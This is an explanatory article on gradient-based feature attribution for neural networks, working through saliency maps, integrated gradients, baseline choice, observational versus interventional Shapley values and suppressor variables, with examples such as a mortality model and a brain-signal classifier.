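# Gradient-based attribution for neural networks, and its limits for features that are functions of the input

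## What a gradient attribution measures

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by differentiating it with respect to the network's inputs. A doctor with a diagnosis from a network that grades eye scans, or a bank clerk with a credit score from one that reads application forms, may want to know whether the network used a particular feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output.

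A trained network takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. For a photograph, the $x_i$ are the red, green and blue values of the pixels; for a credit form, they are values such as income and age. The output may be a probability or the raw score for one class. The weights no longer change after training, so $f$ is an ordinary function, and anyone who has the weights can evaluate it at any point and differentiate it. Seven cases, from a linear model with four inputs to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, will test how much this can tell a user about what a model relied on.

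### The input gradient

The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the output at one example:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} \right)$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and every other input stays fixed. For a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$, the entries are the weights, which are the same at every example. A deep network has no such fixed weights on its inputs, because many layers of nonlinear operations lie between input and output. Near a given example, however, $f$ has a linear approximation whose weights are the entries of the gradient at that example. Both the approximation and the scores change from one example to another.

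Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all $d$ partial derivatives in one backward pass. It first runs the network forward and stores every intermediate value. It then works back from the output to the inputs, using the chain rule to multiply by the derivative of each elementary operation. Where a variable affects the output through several paths, it adds the contributions from each path.

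The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through this calculation for $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The forward pass gives $y \approx 11.652$. The input $x_2$ affects $y$ through both the product and the sine, so the backward pass adds their contributions, $x_1 = 2$ and $-\cos 5 \approx -0.284$, to get $\partial y / \partial x_2 \approx 1.716$. The same pass gives $\partial y / \partial x_1 = 1/2 + 5 = 5.5$.

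This is useful for attribution because it is fast. Computing the whole gradient always takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as long, however many inputs there are. Nudging the inputs one at a time instead requires a new evaluation for each. In the survey's timings for a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation, and nudging took about 29 times as long. Nudging is hardly practical for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

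*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the classifier's class probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image networks and displayed the size of each pixel's derivative as an image, called a "saliency map". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix a defect in the plain gradient that appears in even the smallest examples.

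### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input, which is different from how much each input contributes to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar would return about ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the saver has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second only \$10,000, even though the second has the larger gradient.

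Those last two figures are the scores from gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the present value of its input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, the scores add up exactly to the output minus the constant $b$. For a network, they can be badly wrong, because networks contain many functions that rise and then go flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input, equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only input, it must account for all of the difference. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. This is usually called saturation.

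Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at the gradient along the whole way to the example. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to compare the example, and averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Each input's average is then multiplied by the distance that this input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

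For $\min(x, 1)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the line, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average derivative is therefore 1/2, and the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, the whole change in the output.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient of 0 is the sensitivity of the output at $x = 2$, so a small change in $x$ would not affect the output, although moving $x$ from 2 to 0.5 would halve it. The score of 1 is the contribution of $x$, meaning that the output is 1 higher than it would be at $x = 0$. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same distinction for text models and call contribution "saliency". Someone who asks whether the model used a feature to reach this output usually means contribution. A zero gradient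 at one example is weak evidence that the model didn't use the feature, because the gradient can be zero even when the feature accounts for the entire output.

The problem also occurs in real networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of integrated gradients on the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, describes an image network that gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the label "fireboat". Gradient times input, summed over every pixel, came to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and the pixels that stood out lay under a bridge. When the inventors dimmed the photograph step by step to black, they found that the score was nearly flat above about a fifth of full brightness. The gradients that mattered came from the very dark versions, and in those gradients the boat and its spout of water stood out.

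The scores from integrated gradients always sum to the change in output between baseline and example, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

To prove this, let $p(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $p'(\alpha)$ is the sum over $i$ of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point. Integrating $p'$ from 0 to 1 gives $p(1) - p(0) = f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the scores, so the scores add up to this difference. In practice, implementations replace the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the difference, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Gradient times input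 is the crudest version of this approximation, with one step and a baseline of zero.

Two further properties follow from the formula. If $f$ does not depend on an input, the derivative is zero all along the line, so the input scores zero. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their internals differ, because the calculation depends only on the function.

### What the baseline decides

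Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey give a two-input example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. The model and its prediction are the same in both calculations and only the baseline changes, so a score is hard to interpret without its baseline.

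Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follow a straight line and assign the entire output to $x_1$, which determines the minimum. An older rule from economics switches the inputs from their baseline values to their present values one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and assigns 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They argue for the straight line because, among single-path methods, only it guarantees equal scores for two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values.

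For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, on which an object recogniser's scores are near zero. A pixel that is also black in the photograph has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is zero however much the network's output depends on it.

A baseline is harder to choose for text. A language model receives each word (or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the usual baseline is a vector of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model never learned to treat such a vector as missing information. It instead uses the mask symbol that its own model was trained with, and argues that the path then stays among inputs like those in the training data. That seems a little strong, since a vector halfway between the mask and a word still does not occur in training, but the mask is certainly a better starting point. In an example from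 *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients gave far too much weight to the early words of a text, which obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the answer. The cause was large gradients near the baseline, where the inputs resemble nothing in the training data. The paper concludes that the method does poorly on large language models whenever the path passes through inputs unlike the training data.

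Choices of this kind are probably one reason attribution methods disagree so much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three things called a feature

So far "feature" has meant one of the $x_i$, but people use the word for at least three things, and the gradient applies differently to each.

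A feature may be an input coordinate, such as the red value of one pixel. The coordinate is an argument of $f$, so $\partial f / \partial x_i$ exists wherever $f$ is smooth, and "everything else stays fixed" clearly means that the other pixel values stay fixed. A word in a text is nearly as simple. Its embedding occupies a block of coordinates, and an analyst can score the word by multiplying the gradient by the input at each coordinate in the block and adding up the results.

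A feature may also be a variable inside the network, such as the activation of one unit in a middle layer. The unit is not an argument of $f$, but it becomes an argument of a function if we split the network at that layer. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations there and $F$ is the rest of the network, then $f(x) = F(h(x))$. The derivative $\partial F / \partial h_j$ holds the other units of the layer fixed. It needs no extra computation, because backpropagation computes it on the way to the inputs. Simonyan and colleagues noted that gradient-based pictures work for the units of any layer.

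Research on the internals of language models relies heavily on gradient attribution. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of that research, recommends using gradients to quickly screen large numbers of internal parts before running slower experiments that alter them one by one. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the field rediscovered gradient times input and renamed it "attribution patching".

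Finally, a feature may be a function of the whole input, $g(x)$, such as "the picture is mostly red". A human-named feature of this sort is called a concept. Even if $g$ varies smoothly, as the average redness of the picture does, there is no $\partial f / \partial g$ for backpropagation to compute, because $g$ is neither an argument of $f$ nor, in general, a variable at any layer where one could cut the network.

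Making the picture slightly redder and measuring the change in output doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which pixels change. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with red values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let its redness be $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and the output be $f = x_1 + 3x_2$. Adding 0.2 to $x_1$ raises $g$ by 0.1 and $f$ by 0.2. Adding 0.2 to $x_2$ also raises $g$ by 0.1, but it raises $f$ by 0.6. So $f$ rises by 2 per unit of redness in the first case, by 6 in the second, and by an amount in between if both values increase.

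A partial derivative requires a list of variables, one that changes while the rest stay fixed. The pixels of an image form such a list, and so do the units of a layer. The feature "mostly red" does not come with such a list, so it is unclear whether brightness, the shapes or something else should stay fixed as redness increases. Until someone specifies this, the derivative with respect to redness has no definite value, even given every weight of the network and unlimited computing time.

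### Causes, cases and access

Whether a model used a feature is a question about cause and effect. Confounding is an association between a feature and an outcome that arises because both are associated with something else. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than others, but only because smokers carry lighters. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value while leaving the other causes of the outcome unchanged. Giving lighters to non-smokers would be an intervention, and it would not cause lung cancer.

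A partial derivative describes how a model's output responds to a very small change in one input while the others stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey class all gradient methods as "associational" and say that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about. But whether those assumptions are needed depends on which effect is meant. Suppose a credit model takes income and savings as inputs. The derivative with respect to income gives the effect of slightly changing the income entry on the form while leaving the savings entry alone, which requires no assumptions about the data. Interpreting it as the effect of a pay rise does require them, because a person who earned more would also save more.

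An explanation can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one example, a global one a whole class or dataset. Why this morning's train was late is a local matter (a door jammed); why the line runs late in general is a global one, and the answer may be quite different. Gradients and integrated gradients are both local. Baehrens and colleagues saw this as their strength. They explained a classifier that separated one species of iris, versicolor, from two others. For setosa flowers the explanation was that their petals were smaller than those of versicolor, for virginica flowers that they were larger. An average over all the flowers could have cancelled the two out. The reverse also holds, and the inventors of integrated gradients say so on Unofficial Google Data Science: their method gives insight into the network's behaviour on a single input and offers no global understanding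 directly. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution. Both of those concern one example.)

The last term, "black box", concerns what the user can see. A black-box model is one that a user can query but not inspect. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), like many other papers, also uses the term for a network whose weights are visible but not understood. Gradients can still be computed for such a network, but not when the weights are unavailable, because backpropagation has to run through the network itself.

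Someone who can only query a model can still change numerical inputs slightly, one at a time, with the drawback described above, or train a second model to imitate the first and differentiate that. Baehrens and colleagues trained an imitation for the irises, because their classifier returned only labels and had no gradient. They fitted a smooth model to its answers, with an error of 3 per cent, using four measurements per flower. The explanation is only as good as the imitation, and they warn that fitting the imitation takes care when there are many inputs.

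## A mortality model that never reads body mass index

Linear models are useful for checking an attribution method because their weights show exactly how they use each input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict whether a person would die within five years. Its four inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The survey also recorded body mass index, but Chen and colleagues left it out.

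They then scored body mass index alongside the four inputs, using two common attribution methods. One method gave it zero, while the other gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the real inputs. The second result correctly measures how well body mass index predicts the model's output, but not its effect on that output, because the model never receives body mass index.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

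Both methods compute Shapley values, which come from a 1953 rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. This is the rule from economics that assigned half of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to each input in the earlier example. As a formula, feature $i$ scores the change in output when it joins, averaged over the possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \text{average over orders of } \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

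Here $S$ is the set of features added before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are fixed at their current values. A model can't run with missing inputs, so the analyst fills them in with values from the data and averages the outputs.

The observational method fills the gaps with values that go along with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

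For a person of 80, with only the age known, it averages over the blood pressures and waists of 80-year-olds. The interventional method sets the age to 80 and draws the other inputs from the whole population, 20-year-olds included:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the remaining inputs, drawn without regard to $x_S$.

The observational method can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose $f = 2x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The gradient is (2, 0), but regressing the output on $x_2$ alone gives a slope of $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. That slope is a good prediction, because the output is 1.6 higher on average where $x_2$ is one unit higher. But the output is higher there only because $x_1$ tends to be 0.8 higher too.

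The observational Shapley value uses the same 1.6. At the point (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.6 when only $x_2$ is known (if the two are linearly related), and 2 when both are known. Adding $x_2$ first raises the expected output by 1.6, and adding it second leaves the output unchanged, so $x_2$ scores the average, 0.8, and $x_1$ scores the remaining 1.2. Under the interventional method, setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the expected output at 0, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_1$ scores 2. Body mass index is like $x_2$ because it is correlated with waist circumference.

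A regression on both variables would recover the slopes 2 and 0 because the analyst happened to include the input that matters and because $f$ is linear. The gradient needs neither condition, since we compute it from the function and use no data beyond the example.

### Why the model's inputs count as causes

SHAP, the software with which Lundberg and Lee popularised Shapley values for machine learning in 2017, combined the two methods. They defined the score observationally, but the software used the interventional formula as an approximation because conditional averages are hard to estimate. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this was a step backwards, because the score should have been defined by the interventional formula.

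Their main example has two binary inputs that are always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time, and the model $f = x_1$. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the inputs is 1/2. The observational method gives each input 1/4, because the value of $x_2$ determines the value of $x_1$. The interventional method gives the whole 1/2 to $x_1$.

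To justify the second answer, Janzing and colleagues rely on the distinction, familiar from the credit form, between an entry and the fact about a person that it records. In the world, age may affect blood pressure, or some third thing may affect both. Inside the computer, the output depends on the entries and on nothing else, so one can work out the effect of changing an entry without knowing what causes what in the world. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention:

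$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional method. It breaks the link between the entries it sets and the rest, but preserves the correlations among the rest.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d + b$, the resulting score is closely related to the gradient. When feature $i$ joins, its entry changes from a random value with mean $\mu_i$ to the present value $x_i$, and the expected values of the other terms stay as they were. The expected output changes by $\beta_i x_i - \beta_i \mu_i$, whichever features joined earlier, so averaging over orders makes no difference:

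$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Since $\beta_i$ is the partial derivative, this is the gradient multiplied by the input's deviation from its mean. Integrated gradients give the same number when the baseline is the average person. The formula does not use correlations between features, so body mass index, which has a weight of zero, scores zero for everybody. For nonlinear models, Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but both give zero to an input that the function ignores.

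Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models with simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and the interventional scores had the smaller errors. This adds little to the argument, since they measured error as the distance from $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional score itself. Even so, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for decision trees, default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). People may also find this version easier to follow, since analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that ignores all correlations between the missing features.

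### Confounding that the model has learned

Gradient-based attribution gives no credit to an input that the model ignores, even if the input is associated with the outcome in the data. In this sense, the gradient removes confounding from the explanation, but not from the model.

In the mortality model, a larger waist and a higher blood pressure *lower* the predicted risk of death. The interventional scores correctly show what the model computes, but they are not evidence that a larger waist protects against death. Perhaps serious illness makes people thinner, so that a small waist is associated with a risk that none of the four inputs records. Similarly, if many training photographs of one class carry a watermark, an image network may learn to rely on it. A gradient that shows this reliance correctly describes the network, and the fault is in the training data.

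Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when the effect of changing a model's input is also an effect in the world. They begin with a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, though ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that an input's average effect on the model is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

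- the data contain every relevant variable, and their dependences match the causal structure behind them;
- no input is a consequence of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.

In the ice cream example, adding hot weather as a variable, which increases both sales and swimming, would reduce the effect of sales to zero. These conditions are demanding, and Cheng and colleagues consider a causal interpretation impossible if an important cause is missing and no recorded variable is linked to it.

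The observational score for an omitted feature can still be useful, for example when a lender leaves sex out of a model but other inputs stand in for it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested a similar case with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on using the sex entry. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the observational score stayed about the same.

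Frye and colleagues count the zero score as a failure because any bias in the original predictions remains. That seems too harsh to me, since the score correctly measures the effect of the entry.

An auditor looking for discrimination also needs to measure how the outputs differ between women and men, and the observational score helps with this. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis would also find such stand-ins.

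### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is right in general, and they offer one test in favour of each.

For the interventional method, they used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set up to ten of the top features to their population means, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced much larger falls. This was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the interventional score. The test is a poor comparison of the methods, but it does show what a refused applicant would gain from the interventional one.

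In the other test, on gene discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the true cause. The interventional score for that gene is then zero, which correctly describes the model but doesn't help a biologist find the cause. The observational score spreads credit over the whole group, including the true cause.

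A follow-up by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the problem came from using the Lasso. They replaced it with an Elastic Net, whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features. Interventional scores then recovered more causal genes than they had with the Lasso, and did about as well as the observational scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

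Correlated features cause a related problem when somebody retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. If two features carry the same information, which one the model relies on more varies between training runs. A ranking must therefore change between these models or be wrong about some of them, unless it ties the two features. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof by computer, and found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

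They blame reliance on a single model, not the attribution method, and recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models. That makes sense for the biologist but less for a refused borrower, because one particular model made the decision and the average would include at least 24 others that had nothing to do with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises the same difficulty for neural networks, where even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

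### Inputs that never occur

Setting one input without regard to the others can create people who could not exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) considers an image classifier that happens to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". A method that blacks out pixels to explain a photograph of a dog would partly measure this quirk.

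Frye and colleagues show that the problem can make an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each, all noisy copies of one hidden bit. In 1 per cent of the points, the first five features copied the opposite bit, which made those points outliers. A detector separated the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. The interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The observational scores failed far less often. The detector responds to agreement among the features, which is not a property of any single feature. The interventional procedure mixes features from different points, which breaks that agreement and creates new outliers.

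This objection applies less to the gradient, because the gradient describes an arbitrarily small change to a real example. One remedy that Borgonovo and colleagues propose is similar in that it moves a feature only between neighbouring values on a grid, so the altered points stay close to real ones. But even a tiny step can be in a direction in which the data never vary.

### What training leaves open

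In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas argues that gradients are unreliable because training adjusts a network's outputs without directly constraining its gradients. Two models can therefore agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients.

In the example with two equal inputs, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ give the same output whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so no test on real data can distinguish them. Their gradients, however, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100). Integrated gradients gives the same three sets of scores from baseline (0, 0) to the point (1, 1), even though the two inputs stay equal all along the path.

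Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and models that agree on the data must have the same gradient only along those directions. They propose keeping that part of the gradient and discarding the rest. In the example, all three gradients then become (1/2, 1/2), so the attribution no longer depends on behaviour away from the data, but it also no longer shows which input the model uses. Multiplying by the input minus its mean gives 1/4 for each input, which is the observational score.

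Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured this trade-off using two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.85, and a function that depended only on $x_1$. The observational method ranked $x_2$ first for more than 30 per cent of points, and the interventional method never did. They then changed the function only outside a region holding 99.9 per cent of the data, and the interventional method ranked $x_2$ first for more than half the points. Their compromise intervenes on the inputs but discards combinations outside that region. It ranked $x_2$ first for 4 per cent of points before the change and about 10 per cent after it.

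Other kinds of non-uniqueness are easier to fix. Image classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the raw scores changes each score's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities the same. Differentiating the probabilities instead of the raw scores avoids this problem. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied such a change to a standard image network. The change badly distorted the explanations based on raw scores and did not affect those based on probabilities.

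Srinivas and Fleuret also consider a tiny, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, it changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by 100. Integrated gradients help here because, by completeness, the ripple can change the score of a single input by no more than 0.002.

The importance of the remaining ambiguity depends on what the user wants to know. A reader of Srinivas's post replied that the trouble comes from models that agree "nearly everywhere of interest", and that gradients measure behaviour in regions nobody cares about. But people should sometimes care about those regions. If a typing error raises $x_2$ by 0.01, the output of the model $101x_1 - 100x_2$ falls by 1, while the output of the model $x_1$ doesn't change. The difference between their gradients is a real difference between the models. A trained network has one gradient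 wherever its function is smooth, even if another training run would have produced a different gradient.

Srinivas's remedy is to train models to be smooth. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note that even the best possible classifier is undefined away from the data, where the probability of every class is zero or undefined. They show that when a model responds less to small changes leading away from the data than to changes along it, its gradient lies mostly along the data. They find this property in networks with robust training. In the earlier experiments of Srinivas and Fleuret, a penalty on large gradients lowered a network's accuracy on a set of small photographs from 78.0 to 76.6 per cent, but made its gradients better at identifying pixels the network didn't need. A developer who is still training a model may accept this small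 loss of accuracy, but this remedy doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network already in use.

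## A classifier that relies on an input unrelated to the answer

The mortality model never received body mass index, yet one attribution method gave it credit. The reverse can also happen: a model can rely heavily on an input that carries no information about the answer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a case from brain recording. One electrode picks up a brain signal together with the patient's heartbeat, and a second electrode picks up only the heartbeat. If $z$ is the signal and $n$ the heartbeat, the two inputs are

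$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Suppose $z$ is +1 when the patient imagines moving the right hand and −1 for the left hand, each half the time. Let $n$ be independent of $z$ and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of $x_1$ alone identifies the imagined hand 69 per cent of the time, and $x_2$ alone does no better than chance. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a model that subtracts the second input from the first is right every time.

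The best linear model is therefore $f = x_1 - x_2$, and its gradient is (1, −1) at every example. The two inputs have weights of equal size, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

An input that is almost uncorrelated with the correct answer can even have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical, and the best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first. The first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the second has a correlation of almost zero, but their weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92.

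### A score for where the signal is

Haufe and colleagues propose a different score. The weights describe how to compute the output from the inputs, so they turn the equation round and ask how much of the output is present in each input. To do this, they write each input as a multiple of the output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

$$x_j = a_j f(x) + e_j$$

Taking the covariance of both sides with $f$ removes the remainder and leaves

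$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the heartbeat example $f = z$, which has variance 1, so each input's score is its covariance with the output. Because $n$ and $z$ are independent, the first input's score is $\mathrm{Cov}(z + n, z) = \mathrm{Var}(z) = 1$ and the second's is $\mathrm{Cov}(n, z) = 0$. In the second example the scores are also in the ratio 1 to 0.

Both sets of scores are correct. The gradient of (1, −1) describes what the model does with its inputs, and the covariance score of (1, 0) describes where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue performs a certain function needs the covariance score, and could cut in the wrong place by following the weights. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the heartbeat electrode, because accurate decoding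 depends on it.

The covariance score also describes the model poorly because it can give credit to inputs the model does not use. A third electrode that recorded $z$ perfectly would score 1 even if the model did not use it, and body mass index would get credit in the same way. The score also describes a whole dataset, whereas the gradient describes one example, although *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to single predictions of non-linear models.

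### Importance as association with the target

Haufe and different co-authors later turned this example into a general criticism of attribution methods in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity that the model is trained to predict. This condition is necessary for importance and does not determine how large a score should be, but it does require $x_2$ to score zero.

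In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in a general version of the two-input example. Most methods fail the condition whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated, including the gradient, integrated gradients, both kinds of Shapley value, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example.

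In the heartbeat example, if $z = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of −2, and so do interventional Shapley values. Observational Shapley values also give $x_2$ a nonzero score. The expected output is about 0.64 when only $x_1$ is known, 0 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding $x_2$ first leaves the expected output at 0, and adding it second raises the expected output by 0.36, so its score is the average of the two changes, 0.18.

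A common test of attribution methods, which removes the inputs with high scores and checks whether the model gets worse, has the same property. Removing $x_2$ from the heartbeat model lowers its accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent, so methods that highlight $x_2$ do better on the test. The methods that give $x_2$ a score of zero, including the covariance score, all use the correlations in the training data.

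The 2023 benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues extended the example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. They put the signal in the two left corners and a strong distractor in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner carried no information about the class. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method ranked signal pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at about 0.6, while the covariance score came close to 1. Some methods gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, which had signal and no distractor. The comparison is weak evidence about which definition is better, because the benchmark counted a pixel as important only if it carried signal, which is what the covariance score measures. But it does show that users who read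 these maps as pictures of the signal will often be wrong.

### The model does use the second input

Defenders of the gradient can reply that $x_2$ matters to this model. At (3, 2) the output is 1. Changing only the second entry, to 5, lowers the output to −2 and changes the model's prediction to "left hand". If the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, the model will misclassify 31 per cent of examples. An explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero reveals neither effect. Janzing and colleagues' argument for the interventional method applies fully here, because the output depends on the entries, and $x_2$ is one of them.

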